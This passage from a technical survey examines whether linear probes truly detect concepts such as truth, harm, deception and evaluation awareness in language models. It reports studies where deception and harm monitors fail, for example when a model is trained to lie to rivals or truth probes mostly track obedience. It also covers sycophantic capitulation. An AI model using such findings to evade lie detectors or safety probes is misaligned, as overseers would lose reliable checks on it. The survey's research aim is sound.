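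Choosing the probe differently also helps if a researcher cannot rebalance the training data. Klein's rule is to pick the probe with the highest AUROC on development examples where the concept and nuisance disagree, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food. The rule requires labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. He also tried it with an additional type of probe. To erase the nuisance from this probe, he subtracted the average difference the nuisance made among positives and among negatives. The table gives nuisance sensitivity on Qwen.

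| Concept and nuisance | Highest overall AUROC | Highest AUROC on conflicting examples | Same rule, with erased probes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Occupation, gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Sentiment, first person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Sentiment, negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The rule lowered AUROC by at most 0.012 on average, and by at most 0.007 when the erased probes were available. Performance on conflicting examples is a useful stress test but not a measure of validity, because a score that only reverses the nuisance would be perfect on those examples.

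### Harmful prompts and textual leakage

A probe used as a safety filter can score well without detecting harm if its test prompts don't separate harm from its usual wording. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to distinguish harmful prompts from ordinary ones in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. On new prompts from the same collections, accuracy was always above 98%. On two other collections of harmful prompts, the probes caught between 0% and 43%. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was usually more than 95% accurate on the original collections, so high scores there did not require understanding harm.

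Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o make the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the probes flagged only 0% to 17%, which suggests that they had learned the phrasing of the harmful prompts. They had also learned vocabulary, since they flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

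The harmful and harmless training prompts came from different collections, so the probes could have learned differences in style between the collections instead of harm. These experiments show that this way of training probes fails, but the models may still represent harm in a form that a probe trained on better-matched prompts could detect.

Test sets can leak the label in the same way. Noël (2026) examined a set of 400 items in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. Several groups have used these items to test probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The "testing" items were synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the "deployment" items were real user requests. A classifier that only counted words told them apart with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" and "would" for one class and "write" and "message" for the other. Noël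 also built directions with no content by randomly flipping the labels in the examples that define them. On four models, these directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises an evaluation.

### Negated statements

Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth value and changes little else. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used such edits to test truth probes on LLaMA 30B. The probes were small neural networks introduced in an earlier study, and the paper reports results for the best of ten probes at each of three late layers.

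| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original, on a topic absent from training | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated, with no negations in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated, with original versions and negations on the other topic in training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

The probes did worse than guessing on negated facts, although their success on a new topic had suggested that they tracked truth in general. A probe that ignored "not" completely would classify each negated fact the same way as the original statement, and would be right only about 18% of the time. The actual probes scored between that and 50%, which suggests that they responded only partly to negation. Adding examples helped less than one might expect, even though the training data now included the original version of every negated test statement. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned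 a feature that accompanies truth in simple statements but not in slightly different ones.

Later probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements overcame this failure. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reports a classifier that was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more complex lies. So the negation tests had exposed a fixable defect in the earlier training sets.

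### Searching for truth without labels

Supervised truth probes also inherit the errors of the people who label the statements. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search. It turns each question into a pair of texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No", and rescales the activations so that the words "Yes" and "No" do not themselves separate the two. It then trains a probe p to minimise

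[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The squared difference is zero when the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its negation. The other term penalises a probe for giving both answers 50%. Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a language model other than truth would satisfy these conditions.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give x⁺ a probability of 1 and x⁻ a probability of 0 if the question mentions an animal, and the reverse if it does not. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero. A second theorem shows that any probe can be changed to sort the questions in any arbitrary way without changing a symmetrical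 version of the loss.

These theorems do not show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe could implement it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In one, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about whether film reviews were positive. Contrast-consistent search and two simpler methods that use no labels had identified the reviews' sentiment well on the original prompts, but did no better than chance on the changed ones. The simpler methods sorted the changed prompts by the added word, as did many runs of contrast-consistent search, some with 100% accuracy.

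In a more realistic version, the prompt said what a character called Alice thought of each review. All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When the prompt only implied her opinion, by explaining that she always gives wrong answers about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes still predicted it. The others predicted the correct topic, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to have similar problems, because representing what many different people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

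These probes may not have detected a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one in Alice's opinion. In either case, they did not track the review. Logistic regression with labels worked well throughout, so the information about the reviews was still present, and the labels directed the probe to it.

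### Truth and the prescribed answer

If two concepts have the same label on every training example, the labels can't show which one a probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing and studies it with a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe trained only on ally prompts could track either one, and no held-out test on ally prompts could show which.

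With a rival, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth. Reversing the labels turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x, so on rival trials

AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

Any probe trained on allies will look like an extremely bad truth detector if it follows the prescribed answer. An auditor might conclude that the model has learned to hide the truth from the probe, but the training data could produce the same result in a model that hides nothing.

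Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial. At the last layer, probes trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials had an AUROC of 1.000, so the true bit was still readable. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from separating the two labels, because the probes trained on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many training examples.

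It also doesn't show that the model works out or believes anything, because the prompt states the bit and the activations may only retain a copy. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities under a stated rule. Mixed probes on Gemma stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. However, none of the models in this version lied reliably to rivals.

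Jayabahu compares the problem to the one with negation. A direction found from affirmative statements alone mixes truth with a signal that depends on whether the statement is negated, and adding negated statements separates the two. Adding rival trials also separates truth from the prescribed answer, but it requires labelled examples of the model lying, which an auditor may not have if nobody has yet caught the model in a lie.

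### Role-play

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for aliasing in published probes. They had three open models answer factual questions both as the default assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. For this test, they counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the default assistant consistently says.

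Their data set has 8,916 answers. In its original form, every true answer comes after an instruction to be a helpful assistant and every false one comes after an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting which instruction was given. They therefore also placed both answers after the character's instruction. In a separate test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong one fit it. When the rule required square brackets, for example, the correct answer to 7 + 6 appeared as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

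| What the probe was trained on | Original prompts | Same prompt for both answers | Correct answer breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
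| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The new probe described below | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of the probes scored well on the original prompts. Giving both answers the same prompt pushed two of their scores below chance and hardly changed others. On the formatting test, every earlier probe except one ranked most of the wrong answers as more truthful than the correct ones. The exception had scored 0.196 on the original prompts, so its ranking seems to have been reversed from the start. The likely explanation is that obeying instructions and telling the truth usually go together in the probes' training data, and much of what the probes learned to detect was obedience.

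Von Klinski and colleagues ran two similar tests. In one, earlier examples in the prompt made the false answer more likely than the true one. In the other, the model played a character who privately held a false belief but was not told to express it. Each test made some of the probes fail but not others.

The new probe is an ordinary logistic regression trained on simple statements, their negations, and questions that the model is explicitly told to answer incorrectly. In this last group, the true answer violates the instruction and is unlikely, so obedience and likelihood no longer predict truth. The perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, since the designers built the training data to break that correlation. The score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because no such characters appeared in training, and the probe scored at least 0.900 on all three models.

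### Dependence on the prompt

Many probes come from a pair of prompts, one that evokes a concept and one that doesn't, and the wording can determine what the probe detects. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as an evaluation and six ways to present it as ordinary use. Combining them gave 36 pairs of prompts around the same task text. For each pair, the difference in average activations gave a direction for evaluation awareness.

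Directions computed from the same pair of prompts on separate halves of the tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a cosine of only 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. These directions still have something in common, since random directions in such a large space would have a cosine near zero, but only 27.3% of the variation in the directions was common to all the prompts.

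Two probes with a low cosine can still agree, because different directions can separate the same examples, but in this case their scores disagreed too. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between a model's size and its awareness score was +0.94 with one pair of prompts and −0.82 with another, although both pairs used the same wording for the evaluation. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether awareness rises or falls with size, and both results fall within the range Noël produced by changing the prompt. In this design, differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. More test items would hardly help, and Noël estimates that a fair comparison needs about nine pairs of prompts even if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

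Retraining a probe for each condition adds to the problem. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 14 instructions to deceive rivals. Truth probes retrained on allies under each instruction had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rivals. A single probe trained under one reference instruction scored between 0.875 and 1.000. In one case, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986 on the same trials, although both were perfect on allies. An auditor who saw only the retrained probes' results might have reported that some instructions make the model conceal the truth.

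### Probes that transfer

Other probes have worked outside the conditions they were trained on. Jayabahu cites a 2025 study in which probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception, which was absent from their training. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports that a deception probe built on Qwen also worked on Phi-3 and SmolLM2, two models from other developers. Because activations differ between models, Nyoma represented each one by its cosine similarity to the activations of 48 shared reference texts. The probe also worked across languages and across ways of eliciting lies. Nyoma considers the evidence strongest for languages, but could not rule out an effect of prompt length in Phi-3.

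Transfer can be partial. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests probes that were each trained for one of 16 types of deception. For 8 of the 16 types, the matching probe was among the best three. Many of the probes did well on some types, including hoaxes and forgery, which Natarajan and colleagues take as a sign that the probes share a general signal of deceptive intent. According to Jayabahu, however, they also attribute 70.6% of the variance in their probes' AUROCs to the instructions used in training. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a hypothesis that would explain such mixed results. Under this hypothesis, a model has many truth directions, some general and some specific to a domain, and the geometry of two probes' directions predicts how well one will work in the other's domain.

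A probe can transfer well and still have poor discriminant validity. The probe in von Klinski and colleagues' table that learned from honest and dishonest instructions copies a design from the 2025 study that reported the high transfer scores. It scored below chance when true and false answers followed the same prompt. Testing a probe on a new topic, language or model rules out correlates that are absent there, but if the lies in every data set come from instructions to lie, a probe that detects the instruction will transfer very well.

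Changed inputs can rule out that explanation, but only for correlates that someone has thought to test. A probe must pass such tests to be a clean measure of its concept, but passing is not sufficient, because a test for sensitivity to food doesn't show whether the probe is sensitive to the length of a review or to correlates that have no name. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for specific correlates. But its AUROC was only 0.171 when the characters' false answers and the assistant's true ones followed the same prompt, and the cause is unknown.

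## Interventions that test whether the model uses what the probe reads

Claim 4 requires that truth affect the model's answers, which even a perfect probe for truth would not show. Interventions on a model's activations test this more directly. They have shown that some probe directions strongly influence a model's answers, while others from equally accurate probes do not.

### Information the task does not need

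Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help them choose an answer. They trained others on an equally large sample of ordinary sentences. The table shows how accurately probes predicted tense and two other properties from one type of network. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

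| Property | Network trained on ordinary sentences | Network trained where the property never varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Singular or plural subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Singular or plural object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings. When the embeddings started out random, accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, but it was still almost the same for both kinds of training.

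In a simpler test, Ravichander and colleagues had networks decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and inserted a *c* at random into half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but probes detected it well above chance. Networks with smaller activation vectors retained less information about it, so irrelevant information may survive partly because networks have spare capacity.

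### Projection, patching and steering

Projection removes a direction from an activation. If *w* is the probe's direction and *h* is the activation, the new activation is

h′ = h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] w

The probe's weighted sum w·h′ is then always zero. In the toy example from the first section, *w* is (2, 1) and w·w is 5. The average false statement, (3, 2), has a score of 8, so we subtract 1.6 × (2, 1) and get (−0.2, 0.4). The average true statement, (1, 1), has a score of 3, so we subtract 0.6 × (2, 1) and get the same point. The model then continues from h′. If its answers change, something in the later layers depended on this direction.

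Projection sets the probe's score to 0, which does not necessarily make an activation neutral. In the toy example, lower scores mean "true", but every true statement scores at least 1, so a score of 0 is further towards "true" than the score of any true statement. If the model used this score, projection would push all its answers towards "true". Setting the score to its average value instead avoids this problem.

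Patching copies an activation from one run into another. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) had LLaMA-2-13B label the statement "The city of Toronto is in Canada" as TRUE or FALSE, and stored its activations. They then changed "Toronto" to "Chicago", ran the model again, and replaced the activation at one layer and position with the stored one. If this makes the model favour TRUE, the activation carried information that matters to the answer. They repeated this at each layer and position, and patching had a large effect in three places: the city's name, the end of the statement and the end of the prompt.

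Patching inserts values from a real run and doesn't require a probe. But it copies the whole vector, so it can locate important information without identifying the concept.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation:

h′ = h + αw

In the toy example, setting α = −1 moves the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones, since (3, 2) − (2, 1) = (1, 1). Steering tests whether moving an activation along the direction is enough to change the output. Projection removes the direction to test whether the output depends on it.

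### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested which grammatical properties BERT needs for predicting words. It used null-space removal, which repeatedly trains a new probe and projects out the directions that probe reads, on the last layer's activations until new probes did little better than guessing the most common label. As a control, it removed the same number of random directions. The input included the words to be predicted, so BERT's accuracy was 94% before any removal.

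| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
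| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the model does not use. Probes predicted them far better than chance, yet removing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers and no longer need it in the last one. The result also depends on the task. When the researchers hid the words that BERT had to predict, as in its original training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

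They also found almost no rank correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and the damage from removing that property. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because there were only six properties and raw accuracy ignores how easy each label is to guess. Ranking the properties by how far the probe beats guessing gives a correlation of 0.77 with the damage. But ranking them by the number of directions removed gives exactly the same order as ranking them by damage, so part of the pattern may reflect how much of the activation was left.

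This problem is worst for grammatical relations. BERT's activations have 768 numbers, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage as removing the 738 that the probes had found. The evidence is much better for the 12 parts of speech, where removing random directions lowered accuracy by only 4 points and removing the probes' directions lowered it by 32.

A second control tested whether the removal had also destroyed other information. Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so they concluded that removing grammatical relations had also removed unrelated features.

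### Truth directions that change answers

Marks and Tegmark used patching to locate important activations, then steered LLaMA-2 at the end of each statement. They took the steering directions from probes trained on one subject, such as cities, and tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse. The table shows results for the 13-billion-parameter model.

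| Training statements | How they found the direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

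Intervening along the best direction nearly reversed the model's judgement on a topic that was not in the probe's training data. This is good evidence that the model uses something along that direction when it labels statements.

Logistic regression classified the Spanish statements about as well as the difference of averages did, but its directions had much less effect. The gap was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model. To see how an accurate probe can give a poor direction for steering, suppose an activation is t(1, 0) + f(1, 1), where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and f is an unrelated feature that varies a lot. A probe with weights (1, −1) has a score of exactly t, so it makes no errors. But adding (1, −1) to an activation raises t by 2 and also lowers f by 1. The difference between the two class averages is (2, 0), which changes only t. The best direction for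 reading a concept is therefore not always the best one for changing it, and a failed attempt to steer with a logistic probe does not show that the model does not use the concept.

The direction in the last row of the table came from text with no factual content that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements, so the steering results alone can't show which of the two a direction represents. Other tests do distinguish the probes, since those trained on likelihood did worse than chance on data sets where true statements tend to be unlikely. An intervention can support claim 4 for a correlate of the concept, so it does not replace the tests for claim 3.

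The edits to the Othello model's board representation are more specific evidence, because editing something merely correlated with the board state would be unlikely to produce the right legal moves each time.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

A probe's direction can combine parts that the model uses with parts that it does not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of vectors from a large dictionary:

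h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is how active the feature is in this activation. Training keeps most of the fᵢ at zero, so only a few features describe any one activation. To remove a feature, the researchers subtract fᵢdᵢ from the activation.

One study examined the truth probe from *Truth is Universal* in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to label statements as true or false incorrectly. It ranked an autoencoder's 16,384 features first by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature aligns with the probe, and then by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which estimates how much a small change in the feature would affect the answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

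Removing 16 features shared by both rankings flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features affected the probe's score more than removing the shared ones. The next table compares sets of 16 features with the probe's whole direction, averaged over five runs.

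| What the researchers removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| Features chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% |
| Features shared by both rankings | 12.1% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

The researchers chose the shared features partly for their estimated effect on the answer, which helps explain why these features did better than the probe-only ones. It doesn't fully explain the result, because the features with the largest gradients had little effect by themselves. Removing a feature that aligns well with the probe does nothing if the feature is rarely active. The second row of the table accounts for this by using features chosen for their actual contribution to the probe's score, and these flipped nearly as many answers as the whole direction did. The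 study is therefore stronger evidence against interpreting a probe's weights by themselves than against the probe.

The flips did not make the model more honest. In a sample of 800 statements, removing 16 shared features lowered accuracy from 40% to 33%. The removal changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, which partly explains the imbalance, but "True" answers were still more likely to flip (12% against 4%). Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the shared features supply evidence for "True", so removing them pushes answers towards "False".

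The probe distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, but most answers stayed the same when the researchers removed the probe's direction. They removed it at only one layer, so later layers may have recovered the information from elsewhere. The study also covers only one model and one main task.

### Probe readings that accompany an answer

In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (November 2026), Ghosh tested truth directions in models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. When told to take on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500, the models endorsed 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' readings also moved towards "true" on these statements.

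The persona seems to affect the probe's score and the model's answer by largely separate routes, rather than changing the answer by changing what the model represents as true. Removing the truth directions undid only 0% to 13% of the change in answers. Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. This probe's score had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answer, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect on the answer.

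Ghosh is more confident about the effect than about the mechanism, and he tested only linear probes. He also may not have removed the right directions. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness changes with the model's persona. If the direction for truth also changes, one found without the scholar persona might miss part of what the model uses when it answers as the scholar.

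*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found a similar gap between probing and patching in models that write rhyming couplets. A model that has just read "She felt a sudden sense of fright" might end the next line with "night". Probes could predict the rhyme from the activation at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. This signal grew with model size in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, which could suggest that larger models plan their rhymes at the line break.

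To test this, Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions then followed the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect at any layer. Replacing the activation at the last word of the first line did change these two models' rhymes, so they were still relying on that word when they chose the rhyme.

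The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%, but the difference from the other models is much larger than this uncertainty. The experiment does not rule out a minor role for the line break in the other models, because the original rhyme word was still available and may have overridden the patched information.

### Damage and backup routes

An intervention can change a model's output even if the model does not use the concept. For example, Kumar and colleagues proved that null-space removal can damage unrelated features. Removing enough random directions also ruins a model's predictions, as it did in BERT. A convincing experiment therefore compares the intervention with a random one of similar size and checks that the model still gives sensible answers. Tiwari and colleagues did both, and Gemma still answered either "True" or "False" every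 time.

An intervention can also have no effect even though the model uses the information. Suppose two numbers in an activation are each 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and the next layer outputs "true" if at least one of them is 1. For a true statement, setting one number to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other is still 1. Setting both to 0 makes the model output "false" for every statement.

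Ma and Rui's search for the components that carry the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B shows how testing attention heads one at a time could lead someone to conclude wrongly that none of them matter. Patching any single head at the line break had no measurable effect, and neither did patching together the three heads that attended most to the rhyme word. When the top five were patched together, 46% of completions followed the new rhyme, about three quarters of the effect of replacing the whole activation.

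A model can also rebuild a direction after an intervention removes it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, prevented this by projecting a direction out at every layer. The direction distinguished cases where a model abandoned a correct answer after a user objected from cases where it kept its answer. They considered a direction usable only if its AUROC was at least 0.70.

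| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in answers reversed, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | below 0.70 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the removal prevented about a quarter of the reversals. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction matters, which seems to contradict the finding from amnesic probing. But they compared only three directions, and the confidence intervals overlap enough that the effect in the smallest model could be as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B.

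### When causal tests become trivial

More ambitious experiments test whether a network implements a whole algorithm. In the causal abstraction framework, researchers look for parts of the network that behave like the algorithm's variables. They transform the activations into new coordinates and assign some of these to a variable. Then they run the network on two inputs, copy those coordinates from one run to the other, and transform the result back into an ordinary activation. If the coordinates correspond to the variable, the network's output should change as the algorithm's output would if that variable took its value from the other input.

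The transformation is usually a rotation, which fits the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without such a restriction, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for it. The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every output is reachable from some activation at each layer. Roughly, an arbitrarily complex transformation can identify which two inputs a mixed activation came from, then turn it into an activation that produces the required output.

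They showed that this also happens in practice. Their models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm determined the order of the names and used it to choose between them. With a neural network as the transformation, language models with random weights matched the algorithm on 100% of the test examples, even though these models could not do the task. Linear transformations came close to a perfect match only in a trained model.

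Like an expressive probe, a sufficiently expressive transformation can supply an algorithm that the model doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem does not guarantee that researchers could learn such a transformation from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. Their experiment shows that a learned transformation sometimes does work on new inputs.

One response is to allow only linear transformations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, though there are examples in small networks. If none is found, the restriction would exclude little that matters.

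But linear transformations can also produce false matches, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows with a thought experiment. It starts with a model that correctly chooses "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones, then adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no connection to later layers. The new model behaves exactly like the old one, so gender has no effect on its verbs.

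For example, suppose the new neuron's value, g, is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Let n be the position along the direction that controls the verb, where the verb is "are" when n is above 0. Both subjects are singular, so suppose n = −0.5 for each. A linear transformation can replace g and n with their sum and difference.

| Activation | g | n | g + n | g − n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | is |
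| "The woman" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | is |
| "The man", with the sum from "the woman" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | are |

Copying the sum changes the verb to "are" because the transformation has connected a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output. This makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb when it does not. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found similar false features in pretrained models for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a genuine feature must pass intervention tests, but that passing them does not prove a feature is genuine, even with linear transformations.

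Projection and steering with an ordinary probe are less exposed to this problem, because nobody trains the probe's direction to produce a particular output. In causal abstraction, researchers search for a transformation that makes the interventions work, so success is partly a result of the search. The same would be true if a researcher tried many probe directions and reported the one that changed the model's answers most. Testing the chosen direction on new tasks, as Marks and Tegmark did, helps guard against this.

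### Detectors that read an unused signal

A detector can be useful even if the model does not use the signal the detector reads. Smoke alarms work because smoke and fire reliably occur together, even though smoke does not cause fire. Ravichander and colleagues likewise criticize only the use of probes to explain how a model does its task, and accept that probes can show what information is available in the model's activations.

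In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether seven models would answer trivia questions correctly, then steered the models along the probes' directions at six strengths. Steering corrected none of the wrong answers. Yet for Qwen2.5-7B, a probe could predict errors before the model had written anything, with an AUROC of 0.630. A system could use such a warning to look up the answer or pass the question to a better model.

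The models may have used the signal even though steering did not correct their answers. If a model has not stored the name of a race's winner, moving its activation towards "correct" cannot supply it. A better test would also look for other uses of the signal, for example by checking whether steering makes the model express more doubt. Roy and colleagues also steered at only one layer and position, and acknowledge that a different intervention might have worked.

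This detector is weak, and the probability the model assigned to its completed answer was a better guide. For Qwen2.5-7B, that probability had an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.671 for the best probe. However, the probe can be used before the model has produced an answer.

Relying on a signal the model does not use is risky, because the model's behaviour can change while the signal stays the same. Further training could also erase the signal without making the model any worse at its task. But if the model needs the information to choose its answer, removing it should at least affect the answer. An auditor who uses a probe only as an alarm does not need to establish claim 4, but has to keep checking that the probe still detects misbehaviour.

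## Conceptual arguments about belief, intention and labels

An intervention can show that a model uses a direction, but claim 5 requires the direction to be a belief or an intention. Philosophers have proposed conditions for activations to represent a property, and stricter ones for them to amount to a belief. Intentions are harder to test for, because a probe for deceptive intent requires examples where someone already knows what the model was trying to do.

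### Conditions for representing a property

Machine learning researchers often call any activations a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses a stronger sense from the philosophy of cognitive science, in which a representation helps to explain what a system does. In this sense, a model represents whether a subject is singular or plural only if it would choose its verbs less well without that information. Harding gives three conditions and a test for each:

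- The activations carry information about the property. A probe has to predict it well on unseen examples.
- The model uses this information for its task. An intervention has to make probes for the property less certain, leave probes for other properties almost unchanged, and worsen the output in the expected way.
- The activations can misrepresent the property. On an input where the model fails, moving the probes' predictions towards the correct label has to improve the output.

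The phrase "in the expected way" excludes accidental damage. Suppose a model completes "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If an intervention on grammatical number changes these probabilities to 50% each, the model was probably using number. If the model instead switches to "was", the intervention has changed something else.

Harding illustrates misrepresentation with an imagined case in which BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that BERT has represented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, moving the activation towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. Patching in an activation from another sentence is a weaker test, because BERT might have misrepresented that sentence too.

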